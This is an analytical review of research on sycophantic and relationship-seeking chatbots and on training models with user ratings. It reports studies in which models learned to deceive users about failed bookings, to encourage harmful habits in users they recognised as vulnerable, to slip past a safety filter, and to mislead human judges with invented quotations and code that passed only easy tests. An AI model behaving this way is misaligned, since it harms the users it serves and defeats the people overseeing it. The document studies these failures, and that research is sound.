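| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
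| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also had more trust in the approving AI's competence and honesty. The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, probably in part because they knew much more than the AI about what had happened. Based on the published percentages, average willingness to make amends was about 4.4 with the approving AI and 4.9 with the critical one, so both groups were still more inclined than not to do so.

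The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral adviser. The critical model in the live chats was instructed to condemn the user, which an honest friend wouldn't do, so the gap of 1.03 may partly reflect condemnation making people doubt themselves, as well as approval making them surer. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. They also checked that their approving model endorsed actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so the approving condition is realistic. But the difference between an ordinary chatbot and a balanced one is probably smaller than the table suggests.

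It is also unclear who was right in the live chats. The imagined conflicts came with a verdict from outsiders, so people who felt more in the right after reading an approving answer had moved away from the majority view. The live chats were about real conflicts. The team deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, and nobody heard the other side. Someone whose partner blames her unfairly may be better off if she feels surer of herself and apologises less. The live chats are strong evidence that an AI's stance changes how people see their own behaviour, but weaker evidence that approval left them worse off.

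Each participant saw only one version of the AI, so the higher ratings also don't show how many people would choose the approving answer over the critical one if they saw both. The returning PRISM participants did see answers side by side, and more sycophantic answers had slightly higher odds of being chosen. The critical model was still rated fairly well, averaging about 5 out of 7 for quality in the live chats, even though it was instructed to call people's behaviour unacceptable.

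The first two experiments also varied the tone and stated author of the replies. A warm, informal tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair. Participants trusted a reply more when told that a person had written it, but approval influenced them about as much when they believed it came from an AI. Labeling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect users.

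The content of the replies may explain more. In the live chats, the approving model suggested considering the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical model suggested it much more often. A chatbot could comfort someone and still ask how her sister might have seen the quarrel, but the experiments didn't include a chatbot that did both.

### An ordinary chatbot for comparison

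Braden Hall and William Hart published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026 in which 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated the participant's thoughts, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees").

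People who talked to the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one on appeal, enjoyment and how much people thought.

This supports Cheng and colleagues' claim that their approving model resembled the chatbots people already use. It also suggests that the difference between agreeable and critical advisers doesn't come only from giving both extreme instructions, since the agreeable ones behave much like ordinary chatbots. But Lee gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how similar the ordinary and validating chatbots were.

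Longer messages also aren't clear evidence of better thinking. A person whose adviser disagrees with her might write three paragraphs defending the view she started with. The students who rated mnemonics showed that feeling one has learned something isn't the same as learning it. Hall and Hart didn't measure whether people made better decisions about their relationships.

### Wanting and liking

All of these results come from single conversations or single replies. With repeated use, a person's enjoyment of a chatbot and their desire to go back to it may not change together. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek it out or continue it "wanting". The two usually go together, because people go back to what they enjoy. But in addiction, someone can want a drug or a bet more and more while enjoying it less.

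The ratings a company collects after conversations mostly measure liking, whereas whether users return the next day is closer to a measure of wanting. If wanting can increase without liking, a rise in return visits could come from people who enjoy the product less than they used to.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with AI that tries to befriend its users. Such an AI jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. The team varied this behaviour in Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers $v$ added to the model's internal activations $a$ at one layer:

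$$a \leftarrow a + \lambda v$$

The vector $v$ was learned with a variant of DPO from pairs of answers, one in which the model sought a relationship with the user and one in which it avoided one. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the effect. At $\lambda = 1$ the model is very warm and personal, at $0$ it behaves as usual, and at $-1$ it is cold and formal. Unlike a written instruction, the vector keeps working when a user asks the model to change its manner.

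The main trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census in age, gender and race. They talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a type of topic and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policies with an AI that argued for the policies. About 90% stayed to the end. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

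### Four weeks of conversations

The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with higher doses |
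| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with higher doses |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after the month |

The first two rows matter most for training on ratings. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking AI much more engaging. Over the following weeks they slowly tired of it, while people using the colder AI grew more engaged at about the same rate. After twenty sessions the relationship-seeking AI was still slightly more engaging, but a company that measured engagement only in the first conversation would have overestimated this remaining advantage almost threefold. People liked the relationship-seeking AI more from the start but never found it more helpful.

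The evidence on wanting is mixed. The increase in sadness came mainly from the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good, so people were then rating a bigger loss. The faster increase at higher doses was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The effect on intentions is stronger evidence. People assigned to the relationship-seeking AI became keener to seek companionship from AI in future (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5 points), while a single session had no detectable effect a month later.

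In the one test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. On average, those with the relationship-seeking AI were no more likely to do so than those with the colder one, though the rate was highest at a moderate positive dose of relationship-seeking. The clearest evidence of wanting therefore comes from self-reports.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell.

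| | Wanting rose | Wanting didn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They see signs of developing dependency in the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less. But if liking and wanting had changed independently, about 28% would have been in this group, so the two changed in the same direction more often than chance would predict. Many participants in the group may also have changed only slightly.

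The comparison between doses is more informative because the researchers assigned them at random. For every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking AI instead of the relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. The published figures imply that about a fifth of people with the relationship-avoiding AI showed it too. When people discussed their emotional lives with a relationship-seeking AI, there was one extra case for every 11 people rather than every 23. The trial gives good evidence that early enjoyment fades and some evidence that the desire for AI company can grow anyway, but it doesn't show that a quarter of users are becoming dependent.

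Its results also apply to agreeable answers only indirectly, because warmth and agreement are different traits. In this model they increased together: the average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as the dose increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The trial therefore can't show whether it was the warmth or the agreement that people tired of or became attached to.

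The 0.5 dose of warmth was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while people liked the full dose less. Ratings can therefore discourage warmth that users find off-putting, but not the moderate warmth that had the largest effects on attachment. When the team graded 100 models from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model was as relationship-seeking as a model at a dose of 0.28.

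Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to any of this. Participants clearly noticed it, but it didn't make the AI more likeable, engaging or helpful. Even participants whose AI had no memory found it more personalised when it was relationship-seeking. The PRISM participants had made a similar mistake when they assumed that models they liked knew their preferences.

### Comfort as a benefit

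As with other emotional support, feeling better may be a benefit in itself, whether or not the quarrel is resolved. An expert on technology and mental health quoted in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* says validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge their pain, but becomes dangerous when it enables harmful behaviour or encourages people to take risks. A chatbot that starts by questioning someone who has just lost a parent would be tactless, even if its questions were valid.

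The four-week trial found some comfort of this kind. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder one did, though this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups had the same average on a combined measure of wellbeing, anxiety and depression, with a confidence interval for the difference of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This rules out all but very small average effects, good or bad, over four weeks, but it doesn't rule out large effects on a few vulnerable people or effects that take a year to appear.

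The topic of conversation had a slight effect. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was better off, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. If this comparison is right, debating policy helped people and discussing their emotional lives did them no harm.

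Other evidence on companionship is mixed. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports that one study found both a benefit and a cost. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) covers a review of 12 studies, which concludes that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but that the research falls short of showing true attachment or behavioural addiction. This conclusion fits the four-week trial's results better than the trial's own references to dependency do, because feeling sad when a pleasant routine ends is a mild and common reaction, and most participants' liking and wanting moved in the same direction.

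### What people do afterwards

Intentions are an imperfect guide to behaviour. Someone who tells a researcher she is willing to apologise may never do it, and someone who feels in the right may later get in touch anyway. Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour by having participants write a message to the other person in the conflict. After reading criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after reading approval. The difference is large, but nobody sent the messages and the conflicts were imaginary.

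Some people act on advice from chatbots. Lee cites a survey of 1,019 South Koreans who had used generative AI in the past month, published in October 2026 by the health ministry and a research institute. Of the 449 who had used it for mental health or psychological advice, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show whether the AI had just agreed with them or whether the decisions were bad, but it suggests that effects on judgement can outlast the conversation.

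Researchers could answer more of these questions by following people after a real conflict. A month later, they could ask both parties whether they had made up, and ask the user to rate the original advice again. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Hall and Hart collected later ratings, so their experiments compare immediate approval with immediate effects on judgement and thinking.

### Users who want to be challenged

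The averages also hide people who would rather hear criticism. They can already ask for it, and models can follow such requests to some extent. In 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users, Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti found that an instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut delusion-affirming replies by 73.8%, according to Lee. The researchers don't claim that the instruction would prevent harm to real people.

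A setting for more or less criticism would suit both kinds of user, but it would depend on people knowing when they need criticism. Someone who is sure she is right has little reason to turn criticism on, and she may not notice that it is off. Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that, in written comments after the live chats, 7% of people who had talked to the approving model described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% among those who had talked to the critical one. A user who wants an honest opinion can therefore rate a flattering answer highly because she believes it was honest.

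## What happens when training rewards immediate approval

If people rate flattering answers highly, training a model on their ratings should make it more flattering. Researchers have tested this by training models with approval as the reward and then examining them. Comparing a model before and after training shows what changed, and comparing it with a model trained on a different reward shows whether approval was the cause.

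### Simulated users in four settings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the team treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single ratings instead of pairs, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

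| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit and leave out its costs |
| Booking help | Not hearing about an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Decisions about harmful acts | A good experience after going ahead | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
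| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model mostly behaved well, although it already agreed with users' politics fairly often. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The team found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

The booking tool always failed in these conversations, and users couldn't see its error messages. In this situation, which Lang and colleagues had analysed in theory, hiding a failure earns a better rating than reporting it.

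### Different treatment for different users

In these first runs, all users rewarded bad behaviour. This is implausible for personal advice, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so the team made only some users vulnerable. The model saw notes, supposedly from earlier conversations, which implied either that the user was easily led or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

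A simple calculation shows why being rare doesn't protect a group. Suppose a vulnerable user rates encouragement $a$ points higher than sound advice, and any other user rates it $b$ points lower. If a user with a given profile is vulnerable with probability $q$, encouragement earns a higher average rating when

$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The share of vulnerable users affects this condition only through $q$. If $a = b$, encouragement has the higher expected reward when $q$ is above 50%. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a certain phrase appears in the notes of 95% of them and 1% of other users. A user with that phrase is vulnerable with probability 66%, so encouragement has the higher expected reward. If the phrase instead appears for 50% of vulnerable users and 5% of others, the probability is 17%, and sound advice has the higher expected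 reward.

The result for 2% of users therefore depends on clear clues. Williams and colleagues also tested other kinds of clues, but in a population where half the users were vulnerable. When the only sign of vulnerability was a user's favourite colour, the model learned to target users by it. When the opening message contained subtle hints, the model struggled to tell users apart in one turn but managed it in two. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to identify vulnerable users during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with others. If fewer users had been vulnerable, mistakenly targeting the others would have lost the model more reward, so it might have been more cautious.

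None of this required a user embedding or a separate model for each person. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has the same kind of information in its prompt.

### Safeguards that missed the problem

The team first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. It did little to stop harmful personal advice, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the examples.

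They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter's input showed when a booking had failed, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. The trained model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. In personal advice and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

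Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also gave little warning. Scores often hardly changed after training, and didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data sometimes improved the scores without removing the behaviour. A test that averages over ordinary prompts will miss behaviour that only a few users trigger. A company could look for it in conversations like those it trained on, but outside testers usually don't have such conversations.

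Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the team had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to vulnerable users, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

### What simulated users can show

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined what their simulated users rewarded, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful encouragement. It does show that training can override earlier safety training and teach a model to give harmful encouragement to users who reward it, if the model can recognise them. The team argue that this matters if even a small minority of real users give such ratings, which is plausible. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated an approving adviser higher on average, although their participants discussed quarrels rather than dangerous habits.

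*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows that reward hacking also occurs with real users. A model trained to attract heart reactions began saying goodbye more often. But simulated users become less realistic as conversations get longer. In the experiment with returning PRISM participants, Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users became highly sycophantic from their second message and grew more so, while real users changed only slightly. Most of Williams and colleagues' conversations had only one or two turns, which limits this problem.

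A trial with real users would have meant deliberately giving vulnerable people harmful advice. Trials with real people are safer when the risk is a wrong answer to a reading question.

### Real judges with limited time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then asked people whether the models' answers were correct.

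For each reading question, Llama 2 7B chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The team trained it in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the team didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

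The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the text, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the programs. They earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Change in true accuracy | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
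| Judges' error rate, before and after | 41% → 48% | 43% → 59% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved | 47% → 70% | 41% → 65% | 30% → 48% |

The task-specific training left people worse than chance at judging the answers, meaning they were wrong more than half the time. Programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

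The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The original model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the official ones.

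### A dispute about the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the training code may explain much of this. Carroll also worked on the study with simulated users. The three accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they question how well this experiment demonstrates it.

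They found that the software had cut each text to its first few hundred tokens during training, although the texts averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that around 87% of the shortened texts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the question, the possible answers and the argument, not the text. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the language model could earn more reward only by sounding convincing.

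Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward but gave both models the full text. They also used the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text explains most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges, the training with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

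Wen and colleagues reply that real judges don't have time to check a long article either, so a reward model without the text imitates them fairly. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since many chatbot users ask about things they can't check, but it doesn't explain why the language model should lack the text too. A user who asks about a document normally gives the chatbot the whole document, and being right is then often the easiest way to be convincing. The reading results show what training does when neither the language model nor the reward model has access to the facts, which is a much narrower finding than the original title suggests. The programming results are probably more reliable, because the model could see most of the problems in full and still learned to pass simple tests without writing correct programs more often.

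### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove the incentive to mislead by changing when people give their rating. In their main setting, a shop's chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot knows every product's features, but the customer has to ask. She has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The benefit to her is

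$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she buys nothing,} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature,} \\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if it has the feature,} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the price she pays and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price of any product with that feature.

If she rates the chatbot immediately, her rating reflects the value she expects, as in Lang and colleagues' model. With $b(s \mid y)$ for her belief about the state of the world $s$ after reading answer $y$, and $a(y)$ for what she then decides to do, this is

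$$\sum_s b(s \mid y)\, U(s, a(y)).$$

In RLHS, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what happens after her decision. She rates the chatbot only once she has seen this outcome, so her rating reflects

$$\sum_s p(s)\, U(s, a(y)),$$

where $p(s)$ is the simulator's own estimate, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her. A false claim can raise the first sum just by making her more optimistic, but it can affect the second only by changing what she buys. If none of the televisions has 8K resolution, a chatbot that claims one does will get a high rating now and a benefit of −1 later. An honest chatbot will get a benefit of 0, because she buys nothing.

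The training used simulated customers. When trained on immediate ratings, Llama 2 7B reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit fell to −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, the average benefit rose to 0.18.

### The trial with real shoppers

The team then recruited 200 people to try one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Each person took part in one of ten shopping scenarios and rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. After learning whether the product met the requirement, buyers could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

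| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later satisfaction (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots, although one left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings of that chatbot had no detectable relationship with how much its users benefited, whereas the other chatbot's satisfied users tended to be those who had benefited.

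The statistical evidence is less precise than you would expect from 200 participants, because everyone who used the same chatbot in the same scenario drew on the same pre-written replies. The experiment effectively compares two chatbots in ten situations, though the hindsight version did consistently better. Participants also spent no money of their own, and "later" meant after a few minutes. The trial shows that training on immediate ratings can produce false claims that people regret trusting once they learn the truth, but it doesn't show how people would judge advice after living with its results for a month.

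### When simulated hindsight misleads

Simulated hindsight worked here partly because a product either has a feature or doesn't, and the simulator could look this up. It would be much harder to simulate what happens after someone confronts her sister or leaves her job.

Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot can't persuade the simulator to make a more favourable prediction. But it can still steer users towards decisions that the simulator overrates. If the simulator is too optimistic about people who leave their jobs, for example, training will favour advice to leave. When the team tested a weaker simulator, the same 7-billion-parameter model that they were training, the average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12. This result is reassuring about random errors in a simple shopping scenario, but less reassuring about a consistent bias.

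Even in hindsight, users may not know about the alternatives. Customers in the trial learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement, but nothing about the others. In one failure the team describe, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told her that the only suitable one cost $950, although another cost $770. By the formula above, her benefit was 0.81 instead of 1, but she had no reason to complain. In simulations, the team also tried showing customers full information about all the products, which removes the incentive to mislead them about the alternatives, but real users rarely learn how other advice would have turned out.

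A simulation that stops too early can reward bad advice too. If future benefits count less by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, and the benefit at any one step can vary by at most $R$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two answers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, this is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The danger appeared in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where some simulated users decided to do something harmful. They gave some of their ratings after acting, but the experience was still pleasant and the harm had not yet come, so even in hindsight they rewarded the advice that had encouraged them.

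Simulated raters add another source of error. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 real people in each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time. But a simulator that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still have a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

### Three designs compared

| Study | Who rated during training | What the rater could see | What the researchers measured afterwards |
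|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | The conversation, but not failed bookings or long-term harm | Harmful and deceptive replies, mostly as graded by a language model |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models trained on people's judgements; for programs, two easy tests | The argument without the text; the results of the two tests | Real judges' approval, compared with the correct answers |
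| Liang and colleagues | Simulated customers | The conversation, with or without the outcome of the purchase | Real people's immediate and later satisfaction, benefit and regret |

In all three studies, the model learned to exploit what the rater couldn't see. Only the Arena reward in the second study came from real users' ratings of chatbots, and under that reward the effect disappeared when Chandna and colleagues gave the models the full text. Only the third study measured people's satisfaction at two times and also measured how much those same people benefited. It was also the only one to change what the rater knew while keeping the rest of the training the same, so it is the clearest evidence that immediate judgement caused the problem.

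### Later experiments

These studies used models that are small and old by current standards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) ran additional benchmarks on the models that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate ratings, and reports a systematic increase in indifference to the truth. This widens the range of tests but doesn't independently replicate the training.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two newer models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would win over an audience. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the model learned to write like the version the majority preferred. GPT-4o then checked new messages for problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training.

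| Problem | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 → 30.0 | 23.0 → 24.5 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.0 | 7.8 → 6.6 |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.7 | 1.0 → 1.2 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, most of them only slightly. The paper's most striking increase, 188.6% for social media disinformation, comes from a variant of the training that raised Qwen's rate from 1.7% to 4.8% but lowered Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen also made more misleading claims after training but sold almost nothing extra, so an increase in such claims didn't always accompany greater success. The changes are much smaller than in Williams and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because these audiences had no instructions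 to reward harmful messages.

El and Zou also tested whether the models' success with simulated customers carried over to real people. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training on simulated approval can therefore help a model win approval from real people, although this test doesn't show whether the pitches they preferred were the misleading ones.

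Rewarding approval over a whole conversation could teach a model to win someone over gradually. Williams and colleagues tried this with conversations of up to ten turns, but training was so unstable that the model became no more harmful than it had with one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) instead uses such methods to make dialogue less deceptive.

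## What feedback buttons record in deployed products

The ratings in these training experiments came mostly from simulated users. Companies with a public chatbot have ratings from real users, but only from those who choose to press a button. In Meta's chatbot, users can hold a finger on a message and select a heart. Meta's study *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them as a friendly way to end a conversation.

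Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback through the interface. Three-quarters were under 35 and 63% were men. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and people who had already used other AI tools were more likely to have written a comment. Of the 78 who had never given feedback, about a third didn't know they could. The researchers sought out people who give feedback, so the survey can't show how common feedback is, but it suggests that regular and technically experienced users are overrepresented among those who give it.

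### Missing ratings

Sparse ratings do harm mainly when the people who rate are not a random sample of users. A user may be more likely to press a button when an answer is bad, so the chance of getting a rating depends on what the rating would be. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

Suppose a share $q$ of answers satisfy the user. Satisfied users give a thumbs-up with probability $r_+$, and dissatisfied ones give a thumbs-down with probability $r_-$. Among the ratings that arrive, the odds of a thumbs-up are

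$$\frac{P(\text{up} \mid \text{rated})}{P(\text{down} \mid \text{rated})} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{r_+}{r_-}.$$

If 80% of 10,000 answers satisfy users, and 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 4% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company receives 80 of each. Half of the ratings are negative, although only a fifth of the answers left users dissatisfied.

The standard correction, inverse-probability weighting, counts each rating more heavily the less likely it was to arrive:

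$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{rated}} \frac{f_i}{e_i}$$

$N$ is the total number of answers, $f_i$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and $e_i$ is the chance that the user would rate answer $i$. In the example, each thumbs-up stands for 100 answers, so the 80 thumbs-up stand for 8,000 satisfied users, which gives the correct 80%.

The company doesn't know $e_i$. It sees only that 0.8% of answers get a thumbs-up and 0.8% get a thumbs-down. The same figures would arise if half of the answers were good and satisfied and dissatisfied users both rated 1.6% of answers, or if only 20% were good and satisfied users were four times as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because there are three unknowns and only two observed quantities.

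In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) use a simulation to show how far ratings can understate the share of good answers. They took a public dataset of chatbot answers and classified 62% as good based on GPT-4's scores. They then simulated users who, depending on the topic, were between one and ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad as when it was good. Of the resulting ratings, 26% were positive. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because this corrects for differences between topics but not for dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic.

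Morandi and Viswanathan's own method estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It assumes that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with some leeway in both figures. They write that a company can get these rates from its feedback data, but the data show only how many answers get each thumb, which also depends on the unknown share of good answers. The method's accuracy therefore depends on outside knowledge of the rates. The assumed 7% also happened to be the average in their simulation. When they simulated users who were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, their method was off by 12.5 percentage points and the raw ratings by only 2.5.

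A company can get better information by asking randomly chosen users for a rating. If 60% of them respond and 80% of those are satisfied, the true share of satisfied users must lie between 48% and 88%, whatever the other 40% think. With the buttons in the first example, the share could be between 0.8% and 99.2%.

Hearts bring a further problem, because no heart doesn't mean dislike. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the chance of a reaction as

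$$P(\text{reaction} \mid x,y) = p(x,y)\; t(x,y),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the user likes the answer and $t$ is the chance that she is inclined to react. When there is no reaction, she may have liked the answer without being inclined to react, disliked it although she would have reacted to a good one, or neither liked it nor been inclined to react. The method estimates the probability of each case and trains the reward model to predict $p$ alone.

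The team prove that this gives the right training target on average if the estimated probabilities are correct. But $p$ and $t$ play the same role in the formula, so reactions alone aren't enough to tell them apart. For example, an answer with $p = 0.8$ and $t = 0.001$ gets as many hearts as one with $p = 0.08$ and $t = 0.01$. The team tested the method on three datasets of explicit ratings by simulating which answers users would react to, so the tests don't show whether it can separate $p$ from $t$ for real users.

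### Hearts as a reward at Meta

The Meta team trained the model directly on the probability that a user would give a response a heart, without separating how much users like a response from how inclined they are to react. The team calls hearts an "implicit" signal, although a heart is a rating, unlike a user's return the next day.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to return. Among new users who were equally active on their first day, those who gave hearts to an extra 10% of the messages they received had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return, because people who already like the product may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

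The team trained a classifier on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. Hearts are so rare that they oversampled them, raising their share of the data from 0.1% to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a heart by the same factor for every answer:

$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.001/0.999} \approx 111, \qquad \log 111 \approx 4.7$$

The classifier's log-odds are therefore about 4.7 too high for every answer. An answer with a true chance of 0.1% gets a score of 10%, and one with a true chance of 0.2% gets 18%, but the order of the answers stays the same.

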